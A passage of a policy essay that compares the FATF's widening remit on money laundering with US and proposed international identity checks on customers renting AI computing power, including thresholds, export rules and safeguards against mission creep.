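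Crises help explain the timing, at least for terrorism and tax. In both cases the proposal was older than the crisis. G7 ministers promised in Ottawa in 1995 to cut off terrorists' money, and in 1998 G7 finance ministers called for reports on suspicious money involving tax. The attacks and the financial crisis gave these ideas enough support to pass. No comparable crisis explains the changes on serious crime, and a nuclear test in 2006 did not make the FATF act quickly on proliferation.

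The best explanation combines these. Each new area had real links to the FATF's existing work, which gave governments an argument for expansion. A crisis or a change in priorities created the opportunity, and powerful governments usually pushed for the change. The existing reporting system made it easier for them to succeed.

### Mission creep or an open decision?

In *Mission creep and a credibility crisis* (2019), Keatinge, a financial crime specialist at RUSI, writes that the FATF has undergone "extreme mission creep", but also thinks it may be unfair to blame a technical body that its members direct. Both points can be right, because ministers can openly decide to give an institution a new purpose.

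Countering terrorist financing was a new purpose for the FATF, but G7 finance ministers asked for it publicly and the FATF announced the change. Rodriguez Toribio found no records of the meetings at which members agreed on the special recommendations, so the public knew what they had decided but not who had objected.

Proliferation was also a new purpose, though the Security Council had already ordered the asset freezes. Ministers endorsed the new mandate after officials had adopted Recommendation 7, so refusing would have meant rejecting finished work.

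The expansion into tax is harder to classify. It was no secret, because the FATF consulted the public and G20 leaders had openly attacked bank secrecy. But the FATF made the change by adding to a list, so a voter who read only the mandate would not learn that banks now help to collect tax.

The extension to serious crimes went beyond the drug problem that had prompted the task force, but it stayed within the G7's sentence on money laundering. The recent priorities are mostly not mission creep, because the rules already covered the crimes and ministers endorsed much of the extra attention. Keatinge also counts the FATF's decision to rate effectiveness as well as laws as mission creep, but it falls outside the strict definition because it made evaluations more demanding without changing their purpose.

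ANU's *International Law of Financial Crime* defends the whole system as "truly international" and multilateral, pointing out that UN conventions also require controls on financial crime. That is a fair answer to the claim that the FATF alone invented these duties, but not to the complaint that about 160 jurisdictions follow detailed standards on which they cannot vote.

The least accountable growth happens inside banks, where no minister decides on it. Tsingou describes how a compliance department sets up a programme that no rule requires, perhaps to check the quality of its own work. An examiner praises the programme in a written report, and the bank then can't drop it without a penalty. The examiner may then expect other banks to have one. Tsingou calls this "regulatory creep". It adds duties rather than purposes.

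### Proposals that failed

Members have sometimes limited the FATF's remit. They kept tax out in 1989 and again in 2003, tied the proliferation rule to UN lists, and later narrowed Recommendation 8.

Some plans for the institution also failed. Before the 2019 mandate, members negotiated at length over whether to give the FATF a treaty and decided against it. Rodriguez Toribio argues that powerful members generally prefer informality because it lets them control the body with fewer constraints. In 2016 the FATF created its own organisation to help countries meet the standards. The organisation hired staff but was inactive when Rodriguez Toribio finished the thesis in 2022.

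Most of these refusals limited or delayed a rule. The FATF has never dropped a purpose it adopted, and people keep suggesting new ones. In October 2026, participants at the GCFFC summit recommended extending anti-laundering rules to the financing of atrocities.

There may have been many more failed proposals to expand the FATF's remit. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, notes that the FATF does not usually publish detailed reports of its plenaries and holds many meetings in private. A proposal that one member quietly blocked would leave little trace, so a list of known expansions makes the FATF's growth look more inevitable than it was.

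The five cases also come from a single institution, and each expansion made the next one easier, so they aren't independent tests. The nearest thing to a control case is the UN's attempt in the 1990s to write a convention devoted to money laundering. According to Rodriguez Toribio, it failed because member states disagreed and UN departments competed with one another. The FATF expanded its rules on the same subject that decade. That suggests the FATF's informality helped, but the UN also had far more members to satisfy. The most helpful comparison would be with other G7 task forces, and GCFFC has a working group asking why the FATF succeeded where they did not.

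### The IMF as a check

The International Monetary Fund lends to governments and sets standards, such as those for economic statistics. Unlike the FATF, it has a founding treaty and a large staff, but it has still moved into climate, health and gender. The FATF's lack of a founding treaty therefore can't be the whole reason for its growth.

The IMF's work widened in a similar way to the FATF's. A former senior leader told Liu that the mandate had not changed, but the definition of "macro-critical" had. The IMF uses this term for whatever matters greatly to a country's economy. Much like "serious crime" in the FATF's rules, it lets officials bring in a new subject without rewriting the mandate. Liu also quotes an Australian Treasury paper that says the challenge is "knowing when to stop", since almost everything affects the economy.

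But the IMF met much more resistance from its most powerful member, the United States, which had more often been the one asking the FATF to expand. In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, a senior official in the Biden administration, said that the Fund should not be an expert on climate. In 2025 Scott Bessent, the Trump administration's Treasury secretary, complained that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out the Fund's main work.

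Part of the difference may come from who has to do the extra work. When the IMF takes on climate, it has to staff the work itself. One person Liu interviewed complained that new climate economists were taking posts that would otherwise have gone to traditional macroeconomists, so people inside the Fund and its member governments can see what they are giving up. When the FATF adds a crime to its list, banks do most of the work, and the governments that agreed to the addition may never see what it costs the banks.

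## Whether identity checks on computing customers would widen

Compute KYC would also leave most of the work to private firms. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and many developers rent this computing power, or compute, from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Under compute KYC, those companies would have to find out who their biggest customers are and report some of them to the government. The United States has worked on such rules since 2021 and still has no general rule, but officials have already changed the purpose of the checks.

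### What a cloud company would have to do

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, modelled their plan for the United States on banking. Suppose a start-up wants to rent 20,000 chips to train a language model. The cloud company would:

1. work out the total number of calculations from the chips and hours ordered, which it needs for the bill anyway;
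2. if the total is above a threshold, identify the start-up, its directors and its beneficial owners, including the owners' home addresses and identity numbers, and ask what the computing is for;
3. report the start-up to the government if it fits an official "high-risk" profile;
4. keep records and watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.

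The company would not need to read the start-up's code or data. For customers whose use grows gradually, it could set alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold equal to the computing used for GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time and had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold in 2023.

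Their possible signs of high risk include being on an American sanctions list, having unclear funding, having strong links to a "country of concern", and coming from a country on the FATF's black list. A developer from Myanmar could therefore be reported partly because Myanmar's banks are badly supervised, which has nothing to do with AI.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for cloud companies. Besides keeping records, the companies would help protect AI models from theft, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. The records could have several uses, such as checking whether developers have reported large training runs and measuring AI's environmental impact. They also proposed extending the identity checks to American customers who train the largest models.

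Both papers therefore propose several purposes from the start. Egan and Heim call their scheme a "flexible foundation", which the government could later use to enforce safety or cybersecurity standards. They see this flexibility as an advantage, and it would help a government that needed to act quickly. The same flexibility made the FATF's rules so easy to extend.

### American policy since 2021

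| Measure | Purpose | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of January 2021 | Stop foreign cyberattackers from renting American servers | Foreign customers of any size | Stands, but without a final rule to carry it out |
| Order of October 2023 | Also find out about foreigners training large AI models | Foreign customers training very large models | Revoked in January 2025 |
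| Proposed rule of January 2024 | Carry out both orders | As in the two orders | Not adopted |
| Export rule of January 2026 | Keep military users away from chips sold to China | Remote users of those chips | In force |
| Export rule of November 2026 | Stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting abroad | Customers with a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo | In force |

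President Trump signed the first order on 19 January 2021, a day before the end of his first term. It directed the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to verify and record who was opening accounts. The order set no minimum amount of computing, since a hacker may need only one cheap server.

President Biden extended the idea to AI in October 2023. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), he described the new order as a further step in the national emergency over cyberattacks that was declared in 2015. Biden could therefore use a power that presidents had claimed to deal with hackers to monitor AI training, without needing a vote in Congress.

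The 2024 proposal would have carried out both orders, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required cloud companies to collect every foreign customer's name, address, payment details and beneficial owners, even for a free trial. American customers would have been exempt once the company had established that they and all their owners were American. The drafters linked AI to the original purpose by covering large models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity", a term they defined broadly enough to include generating disinformation. The department compared the plan to KYC rules in other industries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*.

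Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 but kept his own from 2021. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) renewed the emergency for another year and still lists that order among the measures taken under it. The Commerce Department could therefore finish a rule against cyberattackers without a new presidential order.

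Identity checks have entered American law through export controls. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The seller must describe the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures for keeping out military users, and list any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

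The November rule is a bigger change. The bureau had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent the same chip in another country. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already supply this much have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

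To follow this rule, a data centre has to know who ultimately owns its customers. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale rented more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips to a Singapore company called Spring. Spring belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. A check of Spring's registration alone would have found a genuine Singapore company.

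### Has the purpose already moved?

The purpose of identity checks on computing customers widened in 2023, when President Biden's executive order added the monitoring of AI training to checks meant for hackers. This was mission creep in the strict sense, though fairly open, and it ended when the order was revoked 15 months later.

The November 2026 rule, by contrast, rests on export law rather than the cyber emergency, and it has the same aim as the chip controls that began in 2022. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around those controls through data centres in third countries. The rule therefore extends an old purpose to more firms, but anyone who supported identity checks in 2021 as protection against hackers would find that the checks now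 in force serve mainly to limit China's access to computing power.

A crisis may have helped with the timing, as one did for the FATF in 2001. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia. But the proposal was older than the scandal. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have banned Chinese companies from using controlled chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because it would push Chinese customers towards other suppliers, and preferred to restrict only the largest users.

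### What a threshold means in chips and dollars

The October 2023 order set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A single chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million hours, to reach it. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $139 million.

Each time the threshold falls by a factor of ten, the bill does too. The last column is a rough guess at who could afford it.

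| Threshold (operations) | Chip-hours | Cost | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Who might reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $139 million | 100,000 | The largest AI companies |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $13.9 million | 10,000 | Well-funded AI start-ups |
| 10²⁴ | 694,000 | $1.4 million | 1,000 | Drug companies, banks and national laboratories |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | $139,000 | 100 | University groups and small firms |

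A Portuguese drug company that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days would be far below the 2023 threshold but just above one of 10²⁴. The 2023 order also set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. That threshold applied to reports by developers rather than cloud companies, but it shows that a government worried about a particular danger may set a threshold a thousand times lower.

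More efficient training creates pressure to lower the main threshold as well. Suppose developers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years and 10²⁴ in less than seven. If the government chose the threshold because models of that ability can help people attack computer networks, it would have to cut the threshold a hundredfold in that time to keep covering such models. The rule would then apply to projects costing as little as $1.4 million at today's prices.

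Egan and Heim foresaw this and wanted regular reviews. They pointed out that the threshold could also rise if society became better at handling powerful models. But an official who raises it will get the blame if a model just below the new limit causes harm, while few people will notice if the threshold stays too low.

Even a fixed threshold would catch more customers over time. Egan and Heim expected training runs to keep doubling in size every six to 12 months. At that rate, a developer using 10²⁵ operations today would cross 10²⁶ in about 20 to 40 months. They also estimated that experiments can bring a developer's total computing use to two to four times that of the final training run. A cloud company that counted all the chip-hours it billed could therefore catch a customer whose final training run had used only a quarter of the threshold.

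The November export rule instead limits the combined speed of the chips that a data centre, or a linked group of data centres, provides to the customers in question. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". The chips covered by the January rule, such as Nvidia's H200, each score less than 21,000, so exceeding the limit would take more than 570 of them. Renting 570 chips for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $10 million. At the speed assumed above, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The only general limit in force on renting out computing power is therefore much lower than the one Biden set for AI training, though it applies only to customers from certain countries.

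### Pressure to widen the checks

Once a cloud company holds a customer's name, owners, payment details and chip-hours, those records are easy to use for other purposes. If the Portuguese drug company claimed a tax credit for its research, a tax office might want to know how much computing it had actually bought. The 2024 proposal already listed law-enforcement requests for the records as one of its purposes, and that clause did not limit the requests to cases involving cyberattacks.

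The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 give governments a more urgent reason to widen the checks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. None of this requires a large training run, so a scheme with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or even 10²⁴, would miss these attackers.

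A government that wanted cloud companies to catch them would have to return to the 2021 order's approach of checking small accounts, and perhaps check the customers of companies that sell access to finished models. This probably wouldn't work well. Someone who buys resold access doesn't appear in the original seller's records, and the British agency thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. But after a serious attack, ministers may find it easier to announce identity checks than to get thousands of organisations to update their software.

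Sanctions could widen the checks without any change to the compute rules. If a scheme requires cloud companies to check customers against sanctions lists, each new name expands the check, whatever the reason for the listing. The Treasury, which runs American financial sanctions, wrote the November rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule also covers a customer's parent company as well as its address. The bureau had already applied the same test to chip sales in its May 2026 guidance.

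Evasion is another reason to add duties. Some bank customers in the United States split large cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and AI developers could similarly split a project among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggest that the companies share information to detect this. Each company would then learn something about its competitors' customers, and a developer wrongly suspected by one company could come under suspicion at others.

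Firms may also go further than the law requires, as banks do when they de-risk. Before the November rule came out, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). That requirement limits Chinese customers as a group, regardless of what each does with the chips. After the rule, data centres in Asia began looking for American customers for their unused capacity, and the rent for Nvidia's B300 chips fell (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). Some of those data centres probably find it simpler to replace Chinese customers than to apply for a licence.

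### Why compute may not follow banking

Almost everyone needs a bank account, and a person whose bank turns her away may struggle to receive wages or rent a flat. Hardly anyone needs 1,000 AI chips, so identity checks with a high compute threshold would affect a few dozen organisations, which would have lawyers and other suppliers to choose from. Records from the checks would also be of little use to officials looking for ordinary tax evaders or political opponents, because so few people would appear in them.

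The trigger for compute identity checks is also easier to apply. A bank has to guess whether a payment abroad is for rent or for weapons, but a cloud company can count the chip-hours a customer uses. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so there should be few doubtful cases. They cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, and think compute KYC would avoid such costs because it would involve so few customers.

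Both arguments depend on a high threshold. If it were 10²⁴, customers would include many organisations for which AI is a sideline, and more of them would be near the threshold. The 2024 proposal had no threshold for its identity checks. Many small businesses abroad run their websites and accounts on American cloud services, so the proposal would have been much closer to banking than the scheme Egan and Heim wanted.

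Large customers and suppliers can also resist. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Industry and several allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. By comparison, non-profits needed 15 years to get the FATF to rewrite its rule on them.

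The American government has therefore reversed some of its measures as well as adding new ones. It has revoked one order, dropped a worldwide licensing system and left a proposed rule unfinished for nearly three years. The FATF has never given up a purpose it adopted, probably in part because removing a FATF rule takes consensus, while an American president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature.

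A scheme limited to the largest training runs would probably be harder to extend to new purposes than banking rules were. But cyberattacks and Chinese access to chips, the problems now pushing governments to act, mostly involve smaller users. A government that adopts compute KYC because of these problems is likely to choose a wider scheme from the start.

### Limits on purpose, data and time

Congress could write a short, closed list of purposes into law, so that an agency wanting the records for tax or immigration cases would need a new vote. The 2024 proposal was much looser. One of its stated purposes was to "safeguard the national security of the United States", which could justify almost any later use. It also left the technical definition of a large model to interpretive rules, which an agency can normally issue without consulting the public. The Commerce Department could have used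 such rules to lower the threshold for what counts as a large model.

Putting the threshold in a statute would prevent this, but the number would soon be out of date. A compromise would be to let the department raise the threshold on its own and require Congress to approve any cut. But some dangerous models might escape the checks while Congress debated a cut.

Limits on customer data should depend on why it is collected. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's proposal, cloud companies would have recorded the internet addresses from which foreign customers used or managed their accounts, with the date and time. This helps to trace a hacker but is hardly necessary for finding out who is training a large model. Companies would have had to keep the records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used, with no deadline for deleting them. The proposal barred sharing with third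 parties unless it was consistent with the rule "or lawful", which is a weak restriction. Setting a deletion date and requiring other agencies to get a court order for the records would protect customers better.

Time limits are weaker than they look. The cyber emergency declared in 2015 lapses each year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed it every time. They have also issued five further orders under it, one of which has since been revoked. The FATF's fixed terms were also renewed until it got a permanent mandate. An expiry date would work better if only Congress could extend the scheme, and if the government first had to publish how many reports it had received and what it had done with them. If the scheme had produced thousands of reports but few results, legislators would then have to explain why they were renewing it.

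Most of these limits are designed for a separate law on compute KYC, but the identity checks now in force come from export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that export rules are exempt from the usual duty to consult the public beforehand. The November rule took effect the day it was published, two months before comments were due. A law limiting compute KYC would therefore have to cover export rules too, or officials could keep widening the checks through those rules.

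## What an international standard-setter would mean for compute rules

American export rules affect data centres abroad mainly because those data centres want American chips. The rules don't require other governments to find out who is training AI on their territory. A developer who wants to avoid identity checks can therefore look for a country that has none. Several researchers have proposed an international body to close such gaps, and many of them use the FATF as a model.

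### What the proposals borrow

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would write safety standards for the most capable AI systems, help countries apply them and perhaps check whether they do. They cite the FATF as a precedent for all three tasks, and note that many countries adopt FATF standards without being full members because they consider it in their own interests. But legislators have often acted just before a FATF deadline, which suggests that pressure also plays a part.

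*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) offers a more detailed plan. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. Like the FATF, it would check whether regulators get results as well as whether the right laws exist. Certified countries would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them advanced chips. To be certified, a country might have to write these bans into its own law, so that enforcement would continue unless governments agreed to stop it. But if one large market left the scheme, others might follow.

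One suggested standard would require licences for developers, for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. The threshold for models is low enough to cover the Portuguese drug company as well as the largest AI developers.

Later proposals often combine the FATF model with others. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) uses the FATF as the model for a first layer of similar national rules, including compute KYC. He would add export controls and eventually a treaty with inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) starts from a binding treaty with inspections. SCSP, an American think tank, proposes FATF-style peer review of national AI regulators.

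| Proposal | What it takes from the FATF | Pressure on countries that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Shared standards, help with applying them, possibly reviews | Possible limits on access to AI and computing |
| Trager and colleagues | Shared standards, reviews of laws and results, certificates in place of lists | Import bans, and optional limits on chip exports |
| Heim and colleagues | Shared standards and exchange of information | Loss of access to advanced chips |
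| SCSP | Peer review of regulators | Market consequences |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Registries, certification and similar national laws | Treaty enforcement |
| Ansari | Shared standards and peer review, for national rules | Export controls, later a treaty |

In an opinion piece for Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman argues that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already exists worldwide. She has a point about the companies, but a data centre with 100,000 chips is about as easy to find as a nuclear plant, so inspections could work for the largest sites.

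In finance, most of the pressure on a listed country comes from banks that decide for themselves to avoid it, whereas in most of the AI proposals, governments would apply the pressure through trade law.

### A country fails its review

Suppose a small country with cheap electricity joins a body like the one Trager and colleagues propose. A local company owns 40,000 advanced chips there, and an American cloud company owns another 20,000. The country has a good law on data centres, but its regulator has four employees and has never inspected a data centre. Assessors discover that the local company rented half its chips to a customer whose owners nobody had identified. The government agrees to an action plan but misses the deadline, and the body puts the country on a public list.

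The countries that export chips then stop licensing new shipments. Their officials might have started delaying applications as soon as the review began. Similarly, grey-listing formally requires no extra checks, but EU law makes them compulsory. A chip seller would have to obey the licensing decision, whereas an American bank can choose whether to keep a Kenyan bank's account open. One advantage over finance is that a licence refusal is an official decision that someone can publish and challenge.

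But the chips already in the country keep working, whereas a Kenyan coffee exporter needs the banking system for every payment. At the speed assumed in the last section, the local company's 40,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 72 days, so a developer could train a very large model there long before the lack of new chips mattered.

The American cloud company identified its customers properly, but it can't get new chips for this country either. It builds its next data centre across the border, and many of its customers move their work there within weeks. Local software firms have a harder time. If a firm's accounting program relies on a model trained in this country, certified countries will no longer let the program in, so the firm has to switch to a foreign model even though it did nothing wrong.

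The government now needs a new law quickly. The assessors asked for more inspectors and proper checks on large customers. The interior ministry adds a power to see the records of every cloud customer, however small, and ministers tell legislators that the country will get no more chips unless they pass the whole bill by March. Few of them have time to work out which clauses the assessors wanted. Türkiye's government used a FATF deadline in much the same way when it put new controls on associations into a law on weapons proliferation.

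Trager and colleagues suggest that small countries could instead ask the international organisation to monitor local companies for them. That would solve the problem of the four employees and give the interior ministry less of an excuse, though the country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

### Where computing differs from banking

Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations (2025). A body that could influence a few chip suppliers would not need the cooperation of thousands of banks. But its penalties would then depend on a few governments, above all the United States. American companies need no export licence to buy chips at home, so a bad review of the United States would have little effect on them unless other countries were willing to ban their products.

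Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. Very strict controls might speed this up by giving rivals more reason to develop their own chips.

**Computers with no intermediary.** A large AI company can buy its own chips, whereas hardly anyone can run a private bank for their own payments. Ansari sees this as the main limit of the comparison with finance, since a developer with its own chips doesn't need a cloud company. Even where there is a cloud company, it may be the developer's owner or close partner, and Heim and colleagues warn that such firms have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. To deal with this, Trager and colleagues propose licensing developers and data centres directly. That would probably work for big sites, but it is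 more like licensing power stations than KYC.

The United States and China both belong to the FATF, and both have reasons to want less drug money and terrorism. They share far fewer interests in AI, where each wants to stay ahead of the other. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that meaningful global coordination can't happen while this rivalry continues and private firms hold the data on what their models can do. It expects coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The FATF's response to the attacks of 2001 gives this some support, but it also shows that rules made after a crisis may be rushed.

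Chinese interest in reviewing countries is possible. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which uses the Chinese government's phrase "a community with a shared future for humankind", proposes assessing countries continuously and letting violations affect their international reputation. It cites the World Trade Organization and the IAEA as models. Even American allies might object to a body run from Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body judge international standards.

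A FATF assessor can judge a bank supervisor without learning anything that would help a rival bank, but AI assessors might need to know how developers train their models. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave inspections of the leading companies to their home governments. Some secrets could still leak through the standards. If a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the compute threshold should fall, but explaining why would alert its competitors. The organisation could accept a government's recommendation without the technical reasons, much as the IAEA accepts intelligence without learning the sources. Parliaments would then have to pass laws based on a threshold without being told the reasons for it.

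National AI law is also less developed than money-laundering law was when the FATF first widened its standard to match what most members already did. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer and found that only 22% of their provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Nearly all of the 20 would fail a review against a demanding standard today.

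### Fewer havens, more power for officials

The main benefit would be fewer places where developers could train powerful models without oversight. Heim and colleagues fear that some countries would use weak rules to attract business, as Ireland did with low taxes. If only the United States checked customers, it could lose both the business and the ability to see who was training what. Egan and Heim would first approach countries with many data centres, particularly Japan and those in Europe, and threaten to withhold chips only as a fallback.

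This benefit depends on how many chips a haven could get. The November 2026 export rule already restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies, even in countries with no checks of their own. An international standard would make more difference for customers the rule doesn't cover, such as a reckless start-up with owners in a friendly country.

The risk of an international standard-setter is that officials could give it new purposes by consensus, as FATF delegates did in two days in October 2001. After a wave of AI-generated propaganda before several elections, for example, members might agree that cloud companies should report customers who produce "harmful content", and leave each government to define the term. An authoritarian member could then demand the names of everyone who ran a translation model on leaked documents, and tell critics that it was following an international standard.

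Trager and colleagues' plan already leaves some room for this kind of expansion. Data centres would have to report customers who train frontier models, a small group that is easy to define, but also customers who put them to "high-risk uses". That second category could include an opposition newspaper if a government called its work high-risk.

For training runs that cost $100 million or more, the benefit probably outweighs the risk, because the records would name a small number of companies with good lawyers. The case is much weaker for runs of 10²⁴ operations, and weaker still for a duty to report how people use finished models.

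### Design choices and their costs

Trager and colleagues want a board and decision-making rules that keep governments from using the organisation for political ends "outside of its mandate". That would help only if the mandate were narrow, because the G7 worded the FATF's mandate so broadly in 1989 that the FATF could move beyond drugs without exceeding it.

The founders could instead write a closed list of purposes, perhaps containing only the identification of those who train models above a stated size. Officials could adjust the technical details but not add to the list. However, AI changes quickly, and Ho and colleagues already worry that international standard-setting is too slow. If a dangerous new technique needed little training, a body with a closed list could not respond to it without new negotiations.

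The rules could require national parliaments to ratify any new purpose. To allow for emergencies, officials could add a purpose for 18 months, after which it would lapse in any country that had not ratified it. Under such a rule, the FATF's terrorism recommendations would have needed ratification by April 2003. Most parliaments would probably have approved them, but charities would have had a chance to object 13 years before the FATF rewrote its rule on non-profits. Coverage would be uneven, though, and a country that ratified late could become a haven in the meantime. Ratification would also offer little protection where the government controls parliament.

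The body could also mark countries down for doing too much, such as demanding identity documents from small customers or passing the records to the political police. Electrical standards offer a precedent. The International Electrotechnical Commission bars countries from repeating each other's tests, to keep them from making the process more burdensome or political. A mark for overreach would have to count for more in listing decisions than Türkiye's poor grade on non-profits did.

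Governments would object that they have a right to set stricter rules than an international minimum. For example, the EU has put special duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and it should not fail a review for that. Assessors could penalise only measures that a government justified by citing the standard, but a government could then avoid the penalty by not citing the standard. It might be better for assessors to check whether officials used the customer records for anything outside the closed list, although officials would try to hide such use.

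Outside groups could help uncover it if they could file a formal complaint and receive a public answer, which non-profits cannot do at the FATF. RUSI's *Opening the Door* describes the FATF's long-standing "culture of privacy". Britain is the first country to open its evaluation, due in 2027, to researchers and civic groups. If an AI body accepted complaints from outside groups, the best-funded ones would probably come from AI companies that wanted weaker rules. The body could publish who paid for each complaint, but it would also have to protect people who feared their own government, and it could not always do both.

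Finally, the founders would have to decide who votes. Unlike the FATF, an AI body could give a vote to every country it reviews, but powerful countries might then refuse to join. SCSP would instead give votes to companies as well as governments, and more votes to countries with more qualifying AI companies. If the United States had ten such companies and France had one, the United States would have ten times as many votes. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the most advanced AI countries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while also giving seats to other countries and civil society. Their arrangement is probably easier to defend, but a larger and more varied board would take longer to agree on anything, including a limit on its own powers.
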